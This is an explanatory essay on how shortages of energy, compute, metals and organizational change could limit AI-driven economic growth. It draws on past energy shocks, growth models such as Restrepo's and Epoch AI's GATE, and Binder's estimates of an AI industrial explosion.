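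Good policy helped by preserving the incentive to save gas. Germany gave households and firms money based on their past gas use, but they still paid the full market price for each extra unit. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that events confirmed the predictions but stresses that the predictions assumed governments would leave price signals in place. The weather explains little of the saving, since the winter was about as cold as the previous four and mild temperatures accounted for less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022. Germany was unlucky that French nuclear plants and European dams produced less electricity than usual, and its power stations cut gas use by only 2%, when the economists had expected 45%.

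Germany could also outbid other countries for liquefied gas and import ammonia made with gas from elsewhere, which the world as a whole could not do in a global shortage. The first year may not show the full effect, since German GDP shrank slightly in both 2023 and 2024, and some of the lost chemical production may never return.

### The 2026 oil shock

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a worldwide oil shortage. It was the largest oil market shock in history, according to the World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging*. The closure blocked the usual route for about 20% of the world's oil. Other routes and extra production elsewhere reduced the shortfall to 15%, still more than twice the peak loss of 1973, EUCI reports.

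In March, Kilian, Plante and Richter modelled the economic effect of closing the strait for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means*. According to CFO Dive, they estimated that a closure lasting one quarter would reduce world growth over the year by 0.2 percentage points, and one lasting three quarters by 1.3 points. They expected the United States to suffer about as much as the rest of the world.

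Kilian and colleagues' later model, in *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks*, treats the United States separately and gives a very different result. They estimate that the effect on US growth was one-sixth of the effect on the rest of the world and one-twentieth of what it would have been in 1980. The country now uses less oil for each dollar of output and exports more oil than it imports. In the model, world output falls at an annual rate of 1.7%, or about 0.4% over a quarter. Hulten's theorem gives a similar figure. Oil normally accounts for about 2% of world GDP, so losing 15% of it would reduce GDP by 0.3%.

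Growth has held up better than many people feared. In April the International Monetary Fund's worst case was a world close to recession, with oil averaging $110 a barrel in 2026, GDN Online reported. By October the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumed an average of about $96. The IMF then forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Before the war it had expected 3.4% (Gourinchas, 2026, *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities*).

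The 0.3-point gap probably understates the damage, because strong AI investment raised growth in the same months. The average also covers large differences between countries. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) reports that rich economies were resilient, while low-income countries remained vulnerable to the shortage.

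## What growth models say when computing power is scarce

Germany coped with losing Russian gas partly because gas was a small share of its costs. Computing power is also a small part of today's economy, but it would become one of the largest parts if AI did most of the work that people do now. Growth models' predictions for such an economy depend heavily on how fast computing power can grow.

### Labor that investors can build

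A company can use its income to buy more machines, but not to create more people. In a Cobb–Douglas economy where labor earns 70% of income, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and adds the same 23%, so growth from investment alone fades. If AI systems can do people's jobs, investors can double the labor too. Output then doubles, and the extra income pays for the next round of chips and machines.

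*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments that this could produce explosive growth. One is that more AI researchers produce better technology, which raises output and pays for still more researchers. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but in the paper's model growth still accelerates if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase would raise output by more than about 60%.

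Their second argument doesn't need better technology, only cheap AI workers. Suppose an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). At 2023 hardware prices, that costs about $15,000 per worker. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

cost per AI worker < $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

At a cost of $15,000 per worker, the economy has to save and invest 20% of its income, as many Western countries have done. The calculation holds the price of computing constant, but a shortage would raise it. If the cost per worker doubled, the required savings rate would be 32%, which some East Asian countries have exceeded. If it rose fivefold, the rate would be 62%, which no large economy has sustained. Falling hardware prices would lower the required rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that these prices halve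 every 2.5 years.

The third argument is about a single large jump in output. Suppose AI automates 90% of tasks, people move to the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With unlimited AI labor, output rises 100-fold. If chips are scarce, output rises tenfold when AI supplies ten times today's labor on each automated task, and 53-fold when it supplies 100 times. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labor force, so even perfect software would have changed the economy slowly until companies built far more chips.

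### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where an economy ends up if AI can do every kind of work and compute keeps growing without limit. People and computers can both contribute to any task:

work done = human labor + compute used ÷ compute needed per unit of work

The compute needed varies from task to task. It can be so high that nobody would choose to automate the task, even though they could.

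Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work or its value also grows without limit. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, doesn't need to expand for the economy to keep growing, though people would still want it.

Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of design and one of delivery. If computers do both, the design takes one unit of compute and the delivery takes three, so an economy with 400 units of compute and no workers produces 100 units of output. Doubling compute doubles output. Before delivery was automated, extra compute would have produced more designs than the workers could deliver. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute.

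If 100 workers are now added and each delivers one unit, each saves three units of compute. That compute could produce 0.75 units of output, so each worker earns 0.75 units of output. An employer who had to pay more would use a computer instead.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 175 | 75 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 1,075 | 75 | 7% |

Wages stay the same while output grows sixfold, so labor's share of income falls towards zero. Wages for supplementary work are capped too. If a hotel receptionist's wage rose above the cost of the compute that could replace her, the hotel would automate her job.

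Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, also shows that total wages can't fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if workers also need something scarce that the AI economy would compete for, such as land or energy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in their *Discussion* that the model's predictions apply to a world with abundant computing resources. Restrepo puts the world's current capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. All the world's computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than Erdil and Besiroglu's 100 million. How far the world is from abundance is unknown, because nobody knows how much compute human work requires.

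Scarce compute also changes the order and pace of automation. If software becomes capable before there are enough chips to run it, companies first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move gradually to the others. If chips are plentiful and software is the limit, companies automate each task as soon as a program can do it, and wages can drop suddenly. A chip shortage therefore delays the gains from automation but gives workers more time to adjust.

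In a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, better technology adds to growth:

output growth = compute growth × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy that makes 1 ÷ β about 0.32. Compute growth of 23% a year would then be enough for output growth of about 30%. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025 without producing such growth, because the formula applies only after AI has taken over all the bottleneck work. If compute stopped growing, output growth would fade too, even with AI doing the research.

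Restrepo doesn't explain where the compute comes from. To account for physical work, he treats compute, where necessary, as a bundle of computing and energy, but the two can grow at very different rates. If AI's electricity supply grew by 10% a year and chips kept getting 40% more efficient each year, computing could grow by 54% a year, but the more efficient chips wouldn't reduce the energy a robot needs to lift a steel beam.

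### When physical work stays hard to automate

Moravec's paradox, described by the roboticist Hans Moravec in the 1980s, is that computers can do mathematics that few adults can, yet robots still struggle with movements that children find easy. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the paradox to Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks need far more compute than mental ones. If computers can never do some essential physical task, or if compute stops growing before there is enough to automate it, people keep doing that task and keep a share of income.

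In Bara's main case, mental and physical work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, and labor's share of income settles at the exponent on physical work. At an exponent of 0.5, labor receives half of income, and compute growth of 20% a year produces output growth of 10%. The Cobb–Douglas function is an optimistic assumption for growth. If the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work were 0.5 instead of one, and each accounted for half of costs today, unlimited mental work could at most double output. Further growth would depend on better tools for the people doing physical work, or on better robots.

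In Bara's numerical example, computers take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. These dates are unreliable because the example appears to treat an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as its capacity per year. Correcting this multiplies the available compute by about 30 million. In the corrected example, computers could already do all the mental work and could do the physical work within about six years.

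The example also covers only half a million workers. For 3.5 billion workers, the corrected wait for physical automation is about 50 years if compute grows by 22% a year, as Bara assumes. If compute kept tripling every year, the wait would be about nine years, but AI would need around 30 terawatts of power, even if chips became 40% more efficient each year. That is about nine times the average output of all the world's power plants today. If physical tasks take as much compute as Bara thinks, energy could determine when they are automated.

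### GATE

In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, the amount of "effective compute" depends on investment in chips, chip factories, data centers, and research into better hardware and software. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. The compute used for training determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the compute used for inference determines how many digital workers are available to do them. AI, people and machines then produce output, and investors put part of it back into AI.

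GATE represents physical limits in several ways. Users can include an input that investment can't increase, such as land or natural resources. If that input is hard to replace, it holds back growth more and more as automation makes other things abundant. The model also includes limits on energy and hardware efficiency, and accounts for the heat that very large amounts of computing would release.

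Over the next few years, GATE's adjustment costs matter more than its fixed inputs. These costs make a new data center or factory more expensive when companies try to build many at once. The memory market in 2026 is an extreme example, because prices soared while output barely grew.

GATE is a tool for comparing scenarios, so its projections depend on the user's assumptions. In general, automation raises output, which pays for more AI and can accelerate growth. Adjustment costs and scarce inputs slow this process. Uncertainty also tends to reduce investment. An optional part of the model lets investors learn gradually how much compute automation requires.

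The standard version is optimistic about how well the economy responds to a shortage, because it assumes that a single planner who knows the future chooses all investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Real turbine manufacturers are reluctant to expand because they remember the collapse in orders after 2001. The planner also faces no counties that refuse permits and no monopoly supplier of chipmaking machines.

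Other simplifications could make the model too pessimistic or too optimistic. GATE leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would add to growth. It also leaves out shortages of training data. And because it doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks, it can't represent Bara's case, in which expensive physical work limits the gains from cheap mental work.

### The land and energy objection

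Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually limit output, but doubt that this will happen soon enough to prevent explosive growth. By their figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly 100-fold even if land and energy use per unit of output stayed the same.

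Growth of 30% a year would use up a 100-fold margin in under 18 years. On these figures, land and energy don't rule out explosive growth, but they limit how long it could last without large gains in efficiency. Erdil and Besiroglu say that explosive growth would still be possible if full automation took 20 years or less. A 100-fold rise spread evenly over 20 years is growth of 26% a year, so growth would pass 30% only if some years were much faster than others.

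The amount of sunlight and land sets a long-run limit, but it doesn't show how quickly companies could build solar farms. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the question of speed separately, using the fastest growth on record. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is plausible if AI helps build the factories. But China could buy equipment and copy technology from richer countries, which the world as a whole could not do.

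They also use history to estimate the risk of a new bottleneck. Economic growth has sped up about 30-fold since the start of farming, and they count the slowdown in population growth as one new bottleneck over that period. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this estimate because today's economy seems well above the threshold for accelerating growth, and they judge it "unlikely" that scarce inputs will block explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

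In a Cobb–Douglas economy, the threshold is met as long as fixed inputs such as land earn no more than 32% of income. Energy's cost share is far below that today, but it could rise well past 32% during the boom if energy were hard to replace and everything else grew much faster than the energy supply.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises different objections. It argues that each additional AI worker will add less than the last and that the benefits of research will shrink, which would raise the threshold that growth has to pass. It also argues that people have only so many hours to consume things, so spending will shift towards whatever remains scarce. The research argument is the stronger of the two, because a return estimated from past US growth may not hold in an economy 100 times larger. The consumption argument overlooks that most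 people are still far poorer than the rich, and that even the richest can spend on medicine or spaceflight. The article still predicts that AI will speed up growth dramatically for a time.

### Whether better software can replace chips

Better algorithms can do the same work with fewer chips and less power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks the growth in effective compute into three parts. Computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, while investment in hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these multiply to roughly tenfold growth a year.

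If investment stopped growing, the first and last parts would still cut the cost of a given AI task by at least three-quarters each year. At that rate, a task that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The result would be similar if electricity were limited, because better chips and software also reduce the energy each task needs. So even a severe shortage of chips or power would probably not stop today's AI abilities from spreading through the economy.

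Developing new abilities is harder, because research itself uses a lot of compute. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Experiments now also compete for chips with AI agents that write code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by such agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

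Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more researchers or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. For progress to keep accelerating, each trip around this loop has to return more than it started with:

efficiency gained from research × research gained from AI capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

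The first factor is about one, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index of AI capability, in which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. To complete the loop, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, which means about 15% more research for each point.

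The best available estimate is about 9% per point. In a survey that Anthropic published in spring 2026, its researchers reported that AI had made them around four times as productive, over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, cites another survey in which productivity only about doubled, which would mean 4% per point. METR warns against relying on either number, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. The return per point also seems to be rising, so an average over the past year and a half could understate the latest models' contribution.

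A METR experiment suggests that buying more AI labor has limited value in research so far. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The experiment provides direct evidence, though only from one narrow task.

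Many improvements also work well only in large training runs. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others found that training algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple formulas:

capability = algorithms × training compute

capability = (algorithms or training compute, whichever is smaller) × training compute

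If algorithms and training compute are both at 100, each formula gives 10,000. If AI researchers then make the algorithms ten times better, capability rises to 100,000 in the first formula and doesn't change in the second. Under the second formula, a shortage of chips would stop progress however good the software became.

The real relationship is probably somewhere between the two. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If chips became permanently scarce, developers would have more reason to look for methods that need less compute, as companies developed energy-saving technology after the 1970s oil shocks. Economists have not yet been able to measure how well researchers can replace experimental compute. Software is therefore a good substitute for chips in spreading existing abilities, but it is still uncertain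 how well it can replace them in creating new ones.

### Organizations as the slower limit

If organizations take decades to change how they work, extra chips may do little for growth. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by AI's capabilities. They criticize the view, which they attribute to many AI company leaders, that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

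Electricity is a good precedent for this argument. The economist Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories gained little from electric motors for about 40 years after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. Productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

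A delay of that length would prevent explosive growth. A 100-fold rise in output over 17 or 18 years means growth of 30% a year, but over 40 years it means only 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most of the growth would come near the end, because when tasks depend on each other, automating the last few removes the last bottlenecks. Their argument holds only if companies eventually automate nearly everything. If law or custom keeps people in a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-third, output can rise at most eightfold, however many chips there are.

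Recent evidence on businesses supports Kapoor and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These results are far from what a model of rapid automation would predict, though executives may underestimate a technology improving this fast, and new companies built around AI don't have to wait for old ones to reorganize.

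However, GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, and buyers are still competing for memory. If slow organizations were the only limit, chips would sit idle and become cheap to rent. A likely explanation is that software companies and AI developers can use far more compute than they can get, while most other businesses have barely begun to use it. If so, chip shortages would limit AI research and coding now, and slow organizations would limit AI's effect on the wider economy.

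The new chip factories due around 2028 should provide a test. If compute is holding back the economy, output growth should pick up as their chips come into use. If organizations are the main limit, the extra chips should mainly make computing cheaper, and growth should change much less.

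## Whether a fully automated economy would run out of energy or ore

Slow organizations could delay automation for decades, but if companies eventually automated every job, machines would build more machines. Growth would then depend on how quickly mines, factories and power plants could produce copies of themselves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online posts, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculated that output could double about once a year with existing production methods. He found that poorer ore and scarcer fuel would slow this growth but not stop it.

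### How fast machines could build more machines

Binder starts from US government tables of what each of 398 sectors bought from every other in 2017. Other government data show how much equipment each sector owns and how quickly it wears out. Together, these data show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to expand any sector, including the ones that make these inputs.

With a single product, the calculation is short:

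growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacements) ÷ capital

Suppose $100 of machines can make another $100 of machines a year. If production uses up $30 of them and $10 of the old ones wear out, $60 is left to add to the original $100, so the growth rate is 0.60 a year. In the full calculation, all 398 sectors grow at the same rate, and every product has to satisfy

output = inputs used up + replacements + growth rate × stock of that product in use as capital

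The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate that any mix of industries can sustain if the economy reinvests everything it makes. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.85 a year multiplies output by 2.3 each year. The threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is a continuous rate of 0.26.

Binder begins with free labor and adds one cost at a time.

| Assumption, added to those above | Rate at current factory hours | Rate around the clock, with maintenance | Doubling time, around the clock |
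|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and compute cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots lower the rate only slightly because they are cheap compared with the people they replace. A $30,000 robot running day and night does the work of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks.

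Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second. A server with eight GPUs, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, could then replace about 130 workers. Servers to replace all 3.5 billion of the world's workers would need about 320 GW, roughly ten times as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If robots and compute were both ten times as expensive, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

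Restrepo's highest estimate of the brain's computing power is 1,000 times Binder's. At that level, replacing each worker would require over $3 million of hardware, and automating most jobs would not be worth the expense. Binder told a reader that a requirement this high could slow growth substantially, but he expects falling inference costs to remove the problem fairly soon.

Construction time matters more at high growth rates because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A factory that takes a year to build has a lag of about six months, since workers install some of its materials near the end. Building a factory within a year is possible, as Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. An average lag of two years for buildings would cut the growth rate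 from 0.79 to below 0.50.

The largest reduction comes from consumption. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society should save:

growth rate = (Von Neumann rate − discount rate) ÷ η

The discount rate measures impatience, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to waiting for more. His results fit a discount rate of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. With those values, a fully automated economy's output would grow by 26% a year, slightly short of explosive growth, unless its factories ran for more hours than today's.

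The result doesn't depend much on American data. With free labor and less detailed tables, the average for 16 rich countries is 0.54, with a low of 0.39 in Germany and a high of 0.68 in France.

### Poorer ore

An economy that doubled every year or two would soon have to mine worse deposits. Binder estimates how much more capital mines would need as the economy grew, assuming that halving the ore grade doubles the capital needed per tonne of metal.

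| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, for heat-resistant magnets | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium, for some hydrogen equipment | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

All of this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Steel is the main metal in a fast-growing economy, and the best iron ore is only about twice as rich as the worst. Mining also makes up only about 1% of output, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's summary of the series.

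Copper is the bulk metal most likely to cause trouble. Binder assumes that nearly all of the 800 million tonnes mined so far is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital would take another 800 million. S&P Global puts the amount in use at a little over 450 million tonnes. Based on these two figures, expanding the stock tenfold would take between 4 and 7 billion tonnes of new copper, while USGS estimates that identified and undiscovered deposits hold roughly 5 billion. At a growth rate of 0.32, the economy would be ten times larger in about seven years, so copper that looks sufficient for many decades at today's pace could run short within ten years.

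The last of the copper would also be very hard to extract, because below a grade of about 0.1% it no longer forms grains that a mill can separate. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and getting them out takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder expects an economy ten times as large to be mining ore of about 0.15%, close to that threshold, and says his cost estimates probably no longer hold there.

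Aluminum is the main substitute for copper. Motors and transformers wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times larger than copper ones, which most factories could accept, and the metal is abundant in ordinary clay. The 0.02 figure is therefore reasonable if engineers can redesign electrical equipment within a few years. If they can't, mining's small share of output would understate the damage from a shortage, just as gas's 1% share of German spending would have if industry had been unable to use less gas.

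### Oil, gas and an all-electric economy

Fuel is a bigger problem than metal because people burn most of it. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. The same increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the rate only to 0.78.

The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and companies could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that about a third of past production, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital. Expanding the economy fourfold would mean building three more copies of that capital, which would take 1,500 billion barrels, or all the recoverable oil left. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, and companies can turn it into liquid fuel, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the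 climate.

Binder therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. He assumes one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, before accounting for construction lags and consumption.

Binder doesn't complete the calculation for these cases. Applying his lags and savings formula gives about 0.20 for solar and 0.23 for nuclear, which means growth of 22 to 25% a year. That is well above China's growth in its best years but below the threshold for explosive growth. Better technology, or robots that kept factories running with fewer stops, would raise these figures.

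More storage would lower these rates. A reader pointed out that four hours of batteries can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Solar panels without storage allow a rate of 0.68, and the first four hours of storage cut it by a third. If each further four hours required as much extra capital as the first four, 12 hours of storage would lower the rate to around 0.27. Nuclear power would then be the better choice, if reactors took much less time to build than the newest American ones, which each took a decade.

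### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Construction and machinery would make up more than a third of its output, compared with 6% of US output today. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to that mix across 71 sectors, with a planner who expands industry as fast as possible while keeping people's consumption at its present level.

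Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential sectors, because they are already large, which leaves little spare capacity to redirect, and because power plants take a lot of capital. With factories running around the clock, utility output takes 2.4 years to double if construction is instant. If the economy saves half its income and new capital takes six months to become useful, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If it saves 30% and the lag is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

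These times are counted from the point when machines can already do every job, and they assume a planner who makes no mistakes. Binder also leaves order backlogs out of his lags, because most of the wait for a turbine is spent in the queue rather than on building it. That is reasonable for a mature economy with enough turbine factories, but too optimistic for the first few years, when new industries would be competing for equipment that already has a waiting list.

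Davidson and Hadshar describe a more gradual start in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the first phase, AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and eventually factories use machines built atom by atom. Binder also expects factories to hire more people at first, while robots are scarce.

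Binder holds technology fixed and asks how fast existing equipment can reproduce. Davidson and Hadshar instead use trends in technology to argue that industry will speed up later and more slowly than AI research. They think the efficiency of robots doubles every one to four years, and that of AI algorithms every year or less. A robot also takes longer to build another robot than an AI system takes to improve its own software.

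Binder's doubling time of about a year agrees with theirs, which makes the estimate somewhat more credible, although both depend on robots that nobody has built yet. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give a wider range, with output doubling every few years or even months. They expect growth to keep speeding up, partly because more factories would also produce more chips and power for AI, until natural resources become scarce.

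### Faster methods and the least energy that materials need

Today's factories use extra capital to save labor, which would be wasteful if labor were nearly free. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better use of existing and older production methods would allow the economy to double every four to eight months. An automated firm wouldn't need offices or payroll departments. It could buy cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy will soon be many times larger. It could also copy a steel mill from 1947, which used more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel. The savings on offices are the most certain, because the other estimates extrapolate from small changes in wages and machine lifetimes to enormous ones.

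Energy becomes the tightest limit at these speeds. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Growth can't exceed

1 ÷ energy payback time

In an all-electric economy with today's solar farms, the payback time for electricity is 1.6 years, including the energy for all the factories and materials it requires. The equivalent figure for machine tools is about a month. But even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate of a fossil-fueled economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

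Better smelters can't do much to shorten the time a solar power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the chemical minimum energy for turning ore into metal. Using less material saves more energy. Binder designed a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film, weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. With batteries made from iron ore and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it. With factories and delays included, its capacity could double every 16 days.

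This is an upper limit on how fast energy supply could grow, and it is little guide to what anyone will build. Nobody has made such panels on a large scale, and engineers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Production of robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could easily grow more slowly. Once the design supplied around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, it would also need more iodine and cesium than today's reserves contain.

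### Chips, precious metals and customers

In Binder's calculation, chips are a minor industry. Data centers make up only 0.5% of output in his fast-growing economy, so even a large rise in their cost barely affects growth. A reader objected that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that a growing economy can make up for long lead times by starting more factories early. But he admitted he hadn't studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables.

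The objection is strong for the first few years. The tables describe American industry in 2017, when the most advanced chips already came from Asia, and they group machines like ASML's with many ordinary ones. An input can also be hard to replace even if it makes up a small share of costs, as the 2026 memory shortage showed. The objection is weaker over a decade or two, because other firms could learn to build the machines that only ASML makes now.

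Another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Binder's estimates for individual metals leave out both. Gold is the smaller problem, since electronics makers use around 300 tonnes a year and people hold about 200,000 tonnes as jewelry, coins and bars. Silver matters more for a solar economy. Generating as much electricity as the world uses now would take nearly 14 terawatts of solar panels. At 10 tonnes of silver per gigawatt, those panels would need more than five years of silver mine production. Panel makers can use copper instead, and a few already do, so a silver shortage is more likely to change the design of panels than to limit their number.

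Demand might also limit how many times the economy could double. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which could absorb the first three or four doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend on people finding new things to want or on countries competing for military power, neither of which is certain to last.

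Automation may also stop just short of complete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short, because workers could move into those tasks from the automated ones. Growing 20-fold would take about nine years at a growth rate of 0.32 per year.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood." This is mostly right, because Binder's model finds the fastest growth that production methods allow, while real investors face permits, local votes and each other's mistakes. In his summary, Binder replies to a version of this point by arguing that any country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. That makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but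 it doesn't show that growth would come close to the maximum.

### Sunlight and waste heat

However fast an economy gets its energy, it eventually reaches the limits of the planet. The time this takes is

years = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ growth rate

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put present energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. (An exajoule is 278 terawatt-hours.) About 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach Earth each year, and the planet reflects 30% of it. The rest is about 6,000 times what people use. The natural logarithm of 6,000 is 8.7, so energy use growing at 3% a year would match all the sunlight Earth absorbs in 290 years.

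Waste heat sets a second limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat warms it until it radiates as much as it gains. By this formula, using energy from fuels at about 100 times today's rate would warm Earth by 1°C.

| Growth rate of energy use | Years until waste heat adds 1°C | Years until use equals all absorbed sunlight | Years until the surface reaches 100°C |
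|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 152 | 290 | 333 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 58 | 67 |
| 0.32 (Binder, with consumption) | 14 | 27 | 31 |
| 0.59 (Binder, without consumption) | 8 | 15 | 17 |

The last column follows Nachtrieb and Smith's method, and the first applies it to a smaller rise in temperature. Both leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapor, which would increase the warming. Nachtrieb and Smith also ignore the greenhouse effect that already warms Earth. Including it would make Earth reach the boiling point about 17 years sooner at 3% growth and three years sooner at 15%.

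Large errors in the estimated energy limit hardly change when growth would reach it. Solar panels as efficient as the best laboratory cells could supply roughly 1,000 times today's energy use, a sixth of the energy Earth absorbs from sunlight. If the limit is that lower figure instead of all the sunlight Earth absorbs, growth would reach it 60 years sooner at 3% a year and 12 years sooner at 15%.

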